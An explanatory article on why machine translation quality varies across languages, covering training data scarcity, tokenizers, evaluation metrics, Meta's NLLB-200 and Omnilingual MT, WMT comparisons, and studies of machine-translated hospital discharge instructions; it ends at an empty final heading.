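# Machine translation quality gaps across languages and their real-world consequences

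## How machine translation learns a language and how its quality is measured

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one language into another. It works much better for some languages than for others, and the difference in quality between languages within a single system is called its quality gap. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared published translation scores across eight world regions for three somewhat older models (Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o). African languages ranked last for all three.

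### Learning from parallel text

A translation system learns mainly from parallel text, which is sentences paired with their translations. During training, the software takes in a source sentence and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of the translation. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the piece the human translator chose more probable. It minimizes −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the source sentence and yₜ is the t-th piece of the human translation. Nobody supplies grammar rules or a dictionary. If a word or construction is missing from the pairs, the system can only guess or carry something over from a related language.

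Two kinds of system work this way to different degrees. A neural machine translation system is a neural network trained specifically to translate. Examples include NLLB-200, which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages, and the engine that Google Translate adopted in 2016. Such a system usually has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the translation. A large language model, such as GPT or Claude, is a general text model that can do many tasks, including translation. It learns mostly by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, much of it English, and translates when a user asks it to. The distinction has become less clear, since Google now describes Google Translate as supported by language models.

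Translation systems differ in how evenly they perform across languages. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, scored translations with COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, whose scores here run from 0 to 1. Tower-Plus, a language model with 72 billion parameters and extra training for translation, scored 0.875 from English into German, compared with 0.849 for a version of NLLB-200 with 3.3 billion parameters. From English into Tamil, Tower-Plus scored only 0.604, while NLLB-200 scored 0.877. Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, reached 0.901 into Tamil, so the weakness is not common to all language models. The results seem to depend heavily on which languages were in the training data.

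### Where the gap comes from

The main cause of quality gaps between languages is a shortage of parallel text. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) plotted translation quality against the number of sentence pairs for 1,560 languages, testing on Bible passages. Quality shifted clearly at around one million pairs, and again at around 40,000, which is roughly a Bible plus one other source. They call languages below one million pairs low-resource and those below 40,000 extremely low-resource. But some languages with under 1,000 pairs still translate well, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of text, and a few with more than a million translate badly.

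The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text exists in it, although Alastruey and colleagues did not test speaker numbers as a rival explanation. Swahili is the most widely spoken indigenous African language, yet Afrikaans, with far fewer speakers, has more articles on Wikipedia and more documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text. All African languages together make up less than 0.5% of that collection, while Russian alone makes up 13.3%. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland, but it remains mainly an oral language and its speakers use standard Italian for formal purposes, so much of its use leaves no text for a translation system to learn from.

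For many small languages, the only parallel text is scripture. Translators keep the Bible's chapters and verses, so its sentences can be aligned automatically across more than a thousand languages. But its subject matter is narrow, with no vocabulary for modern medicines or immigration forms, and its style is often old and formal. Alastruey and colleagues accept that a model may learn to understand a language from such text, but warn that output modeled on it sounds unnatural and contains errors.

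Web pages cover more subjects, but much of the text that collectors label as a small language is something else. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, checked 100 random examples from a collection labelled as 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs and found 99 unusable. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) reports that in the Yiddish portion of mC4, another web collection, at least 29.8% of documents appear to be machine translations and a further 21.9% are Hebrew. A model trained on those translations learns from text that contains older systems' mistakes.

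Even a low error rate can cause mislabeling on this scale. Suppose a web crawl contains a million Italian pages and a thousand Lombard ones. If a language detector labels 1% of the Italian pages as Lombard, it adds 10,000 Italian pages to at most 1,000 Lombard ones, so over 90% of the pages labeled Lombard are Italian. These numbers are invented, but *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) reports contamination above 90% for some small languages that are closely related to a large one.

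Another cause is how software splits text into tokens, the whole words or fragments that models process. This software, called a tokenizer, keeps sequences that were common in its own training text whole and breaks rare ones into many pieces. The same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another, according to a 2023 finding cited in *The African Language Tax* (2026). Using more tokens raises the cost and reduces how much text fits within the model's limit. It may also lower quality. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 50 comparisons across ten models and five subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50, though only 24 of the results were statistically significant. They tested question answering, not translation, and languages with many tokens per word also tend to have little training data, so the two effects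 are hard to separate.

Sometimes the fault is in the tokenizer's design. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a tokenizer that used about 4.4 tokens for each Nepali word. Its developers assumed a lack of data and twice added more Nepali, with no effect. The cause was an inherited rule that defined a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali writes many vowels as signs attached to consonants, and Unicode classes those signs as marks, so the rule split words at each one. Newer tokenizers, including GPT-4o's, avoid this. Azime and colleagues suspect that a similar problem affects Amharic, which has its own script. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified Amharic texts by topic about as well as English ones but did markedly worse at translating into Amharic.

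A language's differences from English make translation harder even when text is plentiful. The English word "you" does not show gender, number or politeness, but many languages require the translator to choose. When a verb has dozens of forms, most of them may appear only once or not at all in a small collection of text.

A single language label can cover several varieties. Signoroni and Rychlý describe nine competing ways to spell Lombard, most of them tied to a place. Most of the usable text is in western varieties, and almost none is in eastern ones. Even in the standard test set, only around 15% of the sentences follow eastern spelling. Arabic has the same problem on a larger scale, since collectors may file text in a regional dialect under "Arabic". A system can therefore score well for a language and still serve many of its speakers poorly.

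### What token dynamics add

Qian and Scherrer tried to measure some of these causes inside the models. They ran 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 sentences per pair, and introduced the token activation rate, which is the number of different tokens a language sample uses divided by the size of the model's vocabulary. With one small Qwen model, for example, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of 151,669 tokens, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had notably low rates in nearly all the models, and most language models' scores also dropped on pairs that included these languages.

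The activation rate, summed over the two languages of a pair, correlated with the COMET score at between 0.47 and 0.72 for all models except one DeepSeek model, where the correlation was 0.32. Many of the models scored lower when the two languages were further apart, especially in grammar. This may explain why Chinese–French scored lower than French–Italian, although all three languages have high activation rates.

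Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, produced more of this text when the target language had a low activation rate. Reasoning helped some models. The small Qwen model's score for translation into Tamil rose from 0.672 to 0.776 in its reasoning version. For DeepSeek's model, longer reasoning was associated with worse results.

Qian and Scherrer state that they found correlations, not causes, and the activation rate is also hard to interpret. They checked it against two models whose developers had published the make-up of their training data. In EuroLLM, one of the two, Czech, Korean and Arabic each made up 1.5% of the training data, but their activation rates were 4.99%, 2.27% and 1.87%. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and can share tokens with English and German. The rate probably reflects script as well as the amount of training text, so a developer cannot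 use it to determine which of the two to fix.

### Why producing a language is harder than reading it

Translating out of a language means reading it and producing another, usually English, while translating into it means producing it. The table shows Alastruey and colleagues' results for OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS 120B and NLLB-200. The scores are chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

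| Sentence pairs available for the language | GPT-OSS, out of it (to English) | GPT-OSS, into it (from English) | NLLB-200, out of it | NLLB-200, into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 million | 64.6 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 62.9 |
| 1 to 50 million | 49.9 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 46.8 |
| 40,000 to 1 million | 33.6 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 24.6 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 25.4 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| Under 1,000 | 24.3 | 13.4 | 22.7 | 13.2 |

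With ample data the direction hardly matters. Lower down, both systems do worse when they have to produce the language. (NLLB-200 does not support many of the languages in the bottom rows, and the testers substituted the nearest one it does support.)

The asymmetry makes sense because a model translating into English can often infer a sentence's meaning from a few familiar words, the context and similarities to another language, then write it in the language for which it has enormous amounts of training data. To translate out of English, it has to produce the right word, in the right form and with the right spelling, every time. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and Murray (2025) found direct signs of this difficulty inside language models. They tested word translation in 108 language pairs and examined the models' intermediate layers, the stages of calculation before the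 output. In a significant portion of the failures, these layers contained the correct concept, often in another language, but the model failed to turn it into the target word. This happened most with low-resource target languages. Translating single words is much simpler than translating sentences, so the result provides little evidence about grammatical errors.

### Human ratings and automatic scores

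The most trusted measure of quality is a bilingual person's judgment. Medical studies commonly ask bilingual raters to score translations from 1 to 5 on four scales, where higher is better. Adequacy is how much of the original's information the translation keeps. Fluency is how correct and natural the text reads. Meaning is whether the translation still means the same thing as the original. Severity is how dangerous any errors are, though despite the name, a high score means little risk of harm.

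People disagree about such judgments more than one might expect. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared annotators who marked errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations. Their agreement fell well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. Across a wider set of languages, agreement was lowest for low-resource pairs, so human judgment is least dependable for the languages that systems translate worst.

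Human rating is also slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. BLEU counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, and lowers the score of outputs that are too short. The chrF++ score compares short sequences of characters as well as single words and word pairs, which gives partial credit for the right word with the wrong ending. It combines precision (P), the share of the output that matches the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference that appears in the output:

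F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), with β = 2

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision.

This kind of score can be higher for a dangerous mistranslation than for a correct translation, as an invented example, simplified to single words, shows. The reference is "Do not take more tablets" and the system's output is "Do take more tablets". All four output words occur in the reference, so precision is 4/4. Four of the five reference words occur in the output, so recall is 4/5. The score is 5 × 1 × 0.8 / (4 × 1 + 0.8), or about 0.83, although the output reverses the instruction. Another output, "Take no further tablets", is correct, but only "take" and "tablets" match. Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/5, so the score is about 0.42, half that of the mistranslation.

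A human rater would give the first output full marks for fluency and the lowest for meaning and severity. A system can increase its average overlap with a reference translation without reducing its risk of harm. COMET and other metrics trained on human ratings measure more than exact wording, but they too have biases. Developers choose among such metrics by checking them against human rankings, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) shows that the standard check favors metrics that reward adequacy over fluency.

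Scores are also hard to compare between target languages. A Chinese character carries about as much meaning as several letters, so a different choice of word removes more of the overlap with the reference translation that chrF++ measures. In Qian and Scherrer's tests, Google Translate had similar COMET scores from English into Chinese and into Tamil (0.891 and 0.902), but its chrF++ scores were 30.8 and 50.0. COMET is not neutral between languages either. *XQ-MEval* (2026) planted controlled numbers of serious errors in translations from English into nine languages, and found that automatic metrics gave different scores to translations of equal quality in different languages. The scores also fell at different rates as errors accumulated.

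Comparing scores is safer when the target language is fixed. In the table's columns for translation into English, GPT-OSS's score still falls from 64.6 to 24.3 as parallel text becomes scarcer, so a change of target language cannot explain the gap.

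## No Language Left Behind and the attempt to cover more languages

In 2022 Meta set out to double the number of languages that a single translation system could handle. The result was NLLB-200, which translates directly between any two of 202 languages and supports about three low-resource languages for every high-resource one. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022) is the project's long technical report. *Scaling neural machine translation to 200 languages* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, June 2024) is a shorter version published in *Nature*. Meta released the models, data and code free for non-commercial use.

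### From interviews to training data

The team began by interviewing 44 native speakers of 36 low-resource languages, for an hour and a half on average. More than half feared that their languages would become endangered without a sustained effort to keep them in use. An Igbo speaker hoped that better translation would let more people write in Igbo on Wikipedia, and the team later built a translation tool for Wikipedia editors. Most interviewees were immigrants in the United States and Europe, 17 worked in technology, and many spoke fluent English. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about people who speak only a low-resource language, even though they depend on translation most.

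The team next built a test set, FLORES-200. Professional translators put the same sentences into 204 languages, so testers can score a system on any pair. The model's 202 languages give 40,602 translation directions (202 × 201). The team accepted a language only when independent raters agreed with at least 90% of its reference translations. The process took an average of 119 days per language, and 287 days for the slowest.

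Translators also produced NLLB-Seed, a collection of training sentences in 39 languages. A further set in six languages covered other subject areas. The team used this second set to show that a small amount of good parallel text is enough to adapt NLLB-200 to a new subject.

Human translation on this scale could never supply millions of sentence pairs, so the team turned to the web. It first had to identify the language of each page. False positives matter more here than overall accuracy because pages mislabeled as a small language can outnumber the pages actually written in it. Meta's detector had less than half the false-positive rate of CLD3, Google's publicly available detector, on the 95 languages both covered. The team tuned and tested the detector on FLORES-200 sentences, which are cleaner than most web pages, and added handwritten rules where people reported mistakes.

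It then searched the collected text for sentences that happened to be translations of each other. An encoder network turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors whatever their language. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when they point the same way. Software compares the vectors of two large text collections and keeps the closest pairs.

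The No Language Left Behind team kept an existing encoder, LASER, as a "teacher" and trained "student" encoders for single languages or language families to give each sentence a vector compatible with the teacher's. Retraining the original encoder for every new language would have changed all its vectors, including those already computed for billions of English sentences. The method, called LASER3, yielded more than 1.1 billion new sentence pairs for 148 languages. Some of these pairs are bound to be wrong, since two sentences that differ only in a number or a "not" can have very similar vectors.

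Back-translation added more training pairs. A model translates text that exists only in one language, such as Igbo, into English, and the English output becomes the source side of a training pair. A person wrote the Igbo side, so the model learns to produce Igbo from genuine examples. Mined and back-translated data together raised chrF++ scores for translation from very low-resource languages into English by 12.5 points. Costa-jussà and colleagues count a language as very low-resource if it has fewer than 100,000 sentence pairs in their data.

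### The mixture-of-experts model

When one network learns 200 languages, related languages help each other but unrelated ones compete for the same parameters. The largest NLLB-200 model, with 54.5 billion parameters, reduces this competition with a mixture-of-experts design. Some of its layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small gating network picks two of them for each token. The layer's output is

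y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x)

where x is the vector for the token, E₁ and E₂ are the chosen experts and g₁ and g₂ are the weights that the gate assigns them. The gate learns its choices during training. In the last layers of the finished model, the Arabic dialects used much the same experts as one another, and so did languages written in the Devanagari script.

A model this large can memorize a small set of sentence pairs instead of learning from it. The team reduced this by masking the output of some experts during training and by holding back the language pairs most prone to memorization until late in training. In a development experiment, the two measures raised the average chrF++ score for translation from English into very low-resource languages from 39.0 to 41.2, and in the opposite direction from 52.5 to 56.4. But scores for high-resource languages fell from 54.3 to 52.9 out of English and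 from 64.0 to 61.4 into it.

### Checking the translations, and the 44% figure

Automatic scores miss errors of meaning, so the project also used human raters. Under its protocol, Cross-lingual Semantic Text Similarity (XSTS), bilingual raters compare a translation directly with its source and give it a score from 1 to 5 for how well it preserves the meaning, with much less weight on fluency. Some raters are stricter than others, and different people rate Igbo and Icelandic translations, so a calibration step adjusts scores across raters and language pairs.

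Another tool, ETOX, uses lists of toxic words in all the languages to look for added toxicity, meaning insults or obscenities in a translation that have no basis in the source. A word list cannot catch a wrong dosage or a reversed instruction, because these errors contain no offensive words.

The result Meta publicized most was an average improvement of 44% in BLEU over the previous best system, Microsoft's DeltaLM. The comparison used FLORES-101, the older test set with 101 languages, and spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts matching tokens instead of words.

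| Direction | DeltaLM | NLLB-200 | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From English | 26.6 | 34.0 | 28% |
| Into English | 33.2 | 41.2 | 24% |
| Between two other languages | 16.4 | 23.7 | 45% |
| All directions | 16.7 | 24.0 | 44% |

About 98% of the directions in this average do not involve English. A gain between, for example, Tamil and Zulu is real, but the improvement for translation to or from English was only about a quarter. The 44% gain also excludes the roughly 100 languages that NLLB-200 added, since DeltaLM had no scores for them. Because it is a relative gain in BLEU, it does not mean 44% fewer errors.

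### The limits of FLORES-200

FLORES-200 became the standard test for multilingual translation, so its weaknesses affect many later results. For example, it can underrepresent some varieties of a language, as it does with eastern Lombard.

The sentences were also originally written in English, so a test of translation from Igbo into English starts from Igbo text that is itself a translation. Such text tends to be plainer and closer to English than what Igbo speakers write. The organizers of WMT, a yearly comparison of translation systems, avoid this problem by using only texts first written in the source language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, call this precaution crucial because translated sources can distort an evaluation.

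Another problem is that later models may have trained on FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022. Meta removed test sentences from NLLB-200's training data by matching digital fingerprints, but this method finds only exact copies, and other developers may not have removed the test sentences at all.

Meta's researchers took up the objection about coverage themselves. Alastruey and colleagues point out that no high-quality general test set goes beyond 200 to 300 languages. They use BOUQuET, a new test set that Meta built from scratch and has extended to 275 languages. That is only 71 more than FLORES-200 covers, so the Bible is still the only test material for most of the world's languages.

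### Omnilingual MT

In March 2026 Meta released Omnilingual MT, a family of translation models covering more than 1,600 languages. It comes in two designs, both based on Llama 3. OMT-LLaMA is a language model with extra multilingual training. It can also look up similar example translations, which lets users add vocabulary or data for their own language without retraining. OMT-NLLB has an encoder and a decoder, like its predecessor, and can learn from text in a single language as well as from pairs of translated sentences. It can translate from 1,600 languages but into only about 250.

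The new training data include professionally made sentence pairs for 108 extremely low-resource languages, as well as mined and back-translated text. The developers also enlarged the vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and changed how the software splits text in scripts that earlier tokenizers handled badly.

The table compares NLLB-200 with the largest new model, which has 8 billion parameters, on translation from English. The scores are chrF++ on BOUQuET.

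| Resource level of the target language | NLLB-200 | Omnilingual MT, 8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 50 million sentence pairs) | 62.9 | 60.7 | −2.2 |
| Mid (1 to 50 million) | 46.8 | 45.8 | −1.0 |
| Low (40,000 to 1 million) | 24.6 | 30.8 | +6.2 |
| Very low (1,000 to 40,000) | 17.5 | 18.8 | +1.3 |

The new model is clearly better only for low-resource languages. The testers substituted a neighboring language wherever NLLB-200 lacked the right one, so some of the 6.2-point gain probably comes from writing in the right language rather than a neighboring one. That benefits speakers, but it is weak evidence of which model translates better where both support the language. At the very low level, neither score suggests usable text, because a passage in the right language with mostly the wrong content can still share many short letter sequences with the reference.

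Most of the progress was in translating from these languages rather than into them. Alastruey and colleagues had the models translate Bible passages from 1,560 languages into English and estimated how many languages met two quality standards. With Omnilingual MT, 440 languages were "passable", meaning an English reader can probably get the gist, up from 221 with NLLB-200 four years earlier. Only about 130 languages met the higher standard, "good", with either model.

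The estimate also shows that official support for a language is a poor guide to translation quality. NLLB-200 reached the passable bar in at least 19 languages outside its official list, most likely because they resemble languages on it, but it reached the good bar in far fewer languages than it officially supports. For Omnilingual MT, Alastruey and colleagues report "non-trivial performance" when translating from 1,600 languages and into about 1,200. Only about 130 languages passed the higher bar, and only for translation into English, so a hospital that saw just the figure of 1,600 could easily overestimate how many languages the system translates well.

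Several features of the evaluation may make the results look better than they would be in practice. Language models have probably seen the English Bible many times in training, so a model might reproduce a familiar verse after recognizing a few names, without translating the rest. Scripture also covers a narrow range of subjects, which limits the test. The language counts depend on automatic scores, although the developers also collected human ratings for a smaller number of language pairs. Omnilingual MT's models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, matched or beat a general language model with 70 billion, which matters to anyone who has to run translation on a modest computer. But they were compared only with openly available models, so the results do not show how they compare with the best commercial systems.

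### How the leading language models compare

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) offers a better check on commercial systems because people judge the translations. In 2025, bilingual annotators marked the errors in each translated paragraph and then scored it from 0 to 100. The organizers deliberately chose difficult texts, including opinion columns, social media threads and transcripts of speech. The table gives the scores for translation from English into three languages for which the annotators also assessed NLLB.

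| Target language | Human translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 75.6 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 53.5 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 24.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the human translator in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal and one of the two lowest-resource languages in the test. In Icelandic it scored ten points below the human translator, and Claude 4 scored almost forty below. Different people rated each language, so scores are comparable only within a language. Even so, the amount of text available in each language does not alone explain why the gap between the best model and the human translator varies. Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and shares its script, which may have helped.

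NLLB scored well below the best language models in all three. The test put it at a disadvantage, since the segments averaged around 100 words and NLLB was trained on single sentences. But users also need to translate whole documents, so the weakness matters outside the test.

For Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini came first with 9.8 points out of 100, and the professional human translation scored 9.6. Agreement between annotators was 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the lowest for any language in the comparison. This is an extreme case of the low agreement that Almaghout and colleagues found for low-resource pairs. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that Maasai translation is largely unusable, and note that systems often wrote Swahili instead. They are probably right about the systems, but since a professional's work also scored below 10, something must be wrong with either the reference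 translation or the rating, and the scores can't be used to judge how far the models are from competent Maasai.

In the same comparison, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked first on automatic metrics for translation into Egyptian Arabic. Human annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100, while GPT-4.1 received 77.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that the metrics cannot reliably detect. Tencent had also used automatic metrics as a reward in training, so the system had learned to score well on metrics similar to those used in the ranking.

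WMT (2026) added Armenian, Belarusian and Kazakh, and also included three small European languages, Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi. The most detailed scores for the current commercial models come from Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), which tested translation between English and 64 lower-resource languages from FLORES-200 and used other language models to score the translations. Out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1, Gemini 4 Argon 94.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol 93.8. Their scores for a set of 33 mostly larger languages were almost the same, between 94.6 and 95.2. Microsoft's translation service scored 89.1 on that set but 79.4 on the lower-resource languages, and Tower-Plus, the open model that did badly in Tamil, fell from 80.3 to 55.8.

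On these figures, the leading models have almost closed the quality gap, at least in these 64 languages. That would be a large change since 2022. The gap has probably narrowed, but it is uncertain by how much. The scores average translation into and out of each language, which hides any remaining weakness in translating into the smaller ones. The DeepSeek model with the top score was also one of the two judges. With a separate judge from OpenAI, Claude came out ahead, and the three commercial models showed a gap of two to four points. On translation between Mandarin and five languages of China, including Tibetan and Uyghur, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 with one scoring method and 71.8 with the other. Tencent also left Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi out of its WMT average, although a gap is most likely in those languages.

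Judges of this kind can themselves be weak in small languages. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model at Cohere with a language model's ratings as the reward. Overall adequacy improved, but translation got worse for a few low-resource languages, which they attribute to the judge's poor command of those languages. They needed another round of training to fix this. They also had people check a different strong system on nine of the largest languages, using WMT's 2026 texts. Across the nine languages, 24% of the segments contained at least one major error, and in German 37% did.

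## Machine-translated hospital discharge instructions

Patients who leave a US hospital get written instructions about their medicines, their follow-up appointments and the symptoms that mean they should return. The Census Bureau estimates that about 25 million people in the country speak English less than "very well". Most hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, and their record systems hold ready-made leaflets in several languages for common diagnoses. But doctors have to write instructions for a particular patient from scratch, such as to come to the eye clinic on Thursday with records from another hospital. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) reports that emergency departments often have no way to order a written translation of such free text, so many clinicians use Google Translate.

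### Google Translate in the emergency department

Taira and colleagues chose 20 sentences that clinicians in their Los Angeles emergency department often write and translated them into seven languages with Google Translate. Twenty volunteers, each a native speaker of one of the languages, read the translations and explained each one aloud in English. The team excluded health workers, interpreters and linguists to learn what ordinary readers would understand. The volunteers rated fluency, adequacy and meaning, and a clinician on the team rated severity from their explanations. The table shows how often the translations kept the overall meaning.

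| Language | Raters | Ratings with the meaning kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94 of 100 | 94% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 54 of 60 | 90% |
| Korean | 2 | 33 of 40 | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 3 | 49 of 60 | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 31 of 40 | 77.5% |
| Farsi | 2 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 2 | 22 of 40 | 55% |

In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, a warning that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high became a warning about "soybean". The Chinese error is probably more dangerous, since a patient could give up soy and keep taking the blood thinner, while the Armenian error is so absurd that most patients would ask about it. The first Farsi worksheet was unreadable because the software laid out the right-to-left script from left to right.

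The figures for individual languages are rough. Two people produced all 40 Armenian ratings, on the same 20 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 71%. The language rows also sum to 310 favorable ratings out of 380, but the paper reports 330 out of 400. The Tagalog row lists 60 ratings, although four raters with 20 sentences each should have produced 80. If the 20 missing ratings were all favorable, the totals would match. The discrepancy does not affect the Spanish or Armenian results.

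The study may also have overestimated accuracy. The volunteers had lived in the United States for about 23 years on average and spoke English well, so they could sometimes guess the English behind a bad translation, which a patient who speaks only Armenian could not do.

The Spanish and Chinese results agree closely with those of an earlier study by Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (2019) reported that 92% of 647 sentences were translated accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. It found potential for significant harm in 2% of the Spanish translations and 8% of the Chinese ones.

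*Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate in Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% accuracy across 26 languages. Amharic, French, Oromo, Portuguese and Yoruba fell below 90%, and no trait of a language predicted its score. The low scores for French and Portuguese are surprising because both have plenty of parallel text. The reviewers described themselves as fluent and answered yes-or-no questions about instructions for three invented visits, so differences between reviewers may explain some of the variation between languages.

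### Comparison with professional translators

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compares machine and professional translations of the same text, so the machine's accuracy can be judged against that of professionals. The researchers divided 34 instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had issued to families, with a median length of 243 words, into 148 sections. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural machine translation system, each translated all of them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored the sections without knowing whether a person or the software had translated them. The same person scored both versions of each instruction, so a strict scorer could not put one side at a disadvantage.

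An error counted as clinically impactful if it scored 1 to 3 for severity, meaning it would delay care, impair it or harm the patient. In one example, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a "test tube" whose position parents had to check before each feeding. In another, a warning that a child could have changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry". A third translation left out the instruction to take rescue medicine when symptoms worsened.

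| Language | Sections with a clinically impactful error, machine | Professional | Whole instructions with at least one, machine | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professional translators' Chinese instructions contained at least one clinically impactful error. Professional translation was still far safer than machine translation in every language except Spanish.

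The Spanish machine translations were good, but the study didn't show that they were as good as professional ones on every measure. Before the test, Martos and colleagues decided to count machine translation as no worse than professional translation if they could rule out a deficit of 0.2 points or more on the five-point scales. It met that standard for adequacy and severity, narrowly missed it for meaning and clearly failed it for fluency. Eight machine-translated Spanish instructions contained a clinically impactful error, compared with four professional ones. With only 34 instructions, that gap could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a real difference.

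Azure's system lets customers add their own translated documents, and the team supplied 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Microsoft had not enabled this option for Somali, the language that most needed improvement. In a small trial, only the Vietnamese output improved, so the team used the customized version for Vietnamese and the standard version for the other languages.

These were real instructions, but staff had assembled 27 of the 34 entirely from templates, which a hospital could have had professionally translated once and reused. Free text is likely to be harder to translate. In the sentences that Khoong and colleagues studied, a spelling or grammar mistake in the English raised the odds of a mistranslation about 2.6 times in both Spanish and Chinese. Google Translate also mistranslated ordinary words used in a special medical sense. "Hold the kidney medicine"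 means to stop taking it, but the Spanish translation meant "keep the medicine" and the Chinese meant "keep taking the medicine". The clinicians rated both errors life-threatening.

### Language models and post-editing

Seattle's informatics staff had preferred a neural machine translation system because they feared that a large language model would invent content. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues tested a language model on free-text instructions, which were scarce in the Seattle sample. They took 20 instructions from a children's hospital, averaging 75 words each, and compared three translations of each: one by GPT-4o, one by a professional, and one by GPT-4o that a professional then corrected, a method called post-editing. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations without knowing how each was produced.

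GPT-4o did worst in Armenian and Somali. Its Armenian translations scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. It did somewhat worse than professionals in Arabic and Chinese, and about as well in Spanish and Bengali. The Bengali result was surprising because researchers usually class Bengali among the languages with little digital text. The Somali result matches the Seattle result, although the two hospitals used different kinds of system and different texts. Together, the two results are good evidence that Somali families could not safely rely on the machine translation available at the time.

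Post-edited translations roughly matched professional ones in all six languages, and raters gave them higher overall scores in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish. One likely reason is that a post-editor starts with a complete draft and can concentrate on finding mistakes, while mistakes by a translator working alone may go unnoticed. Post-editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 for translation from scratch. In Armenian it saved less than two minutes (11.2 against 13.0) because the machine draft needed so much correction.

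The Somali times do not fit that explanation. GPT-4o's Somali drafts were also poor, yet post-editing took only 3.9 minutes, compared with 21.0 for translating from scratch. The edited texts scored below the professional translations for adequacy and fluency, but not for meaning, severity or overall quality. The editor may have accepted too much of the draft. Brewster and colleagues warn of this risk in general but did not test whether it happened here.

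Faster editing would also remove only part of the delay that leads doctors to use Google Translate. Martos and colleagues put the usual wait for a professional translation at several days, and 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases. At the speeds Brewster and colleagues measured, a professional would need about 55 minutes to translate the median Seattle instruction, and a post-editor would need about 23. Most of a several-day wait must therefore come from placing the order and finding a person to do the work.

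Two smaller comparisons suggest that language models had already overtaken Google Translate in some languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences accurately in Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, and the potential for clinical harm was at most 6%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful errors by ChatGPT-4 in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese or Vietnamese, but several by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot. That study used only four instructions, and the tools dated from September 2024.

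### Newer models and the back-translation check

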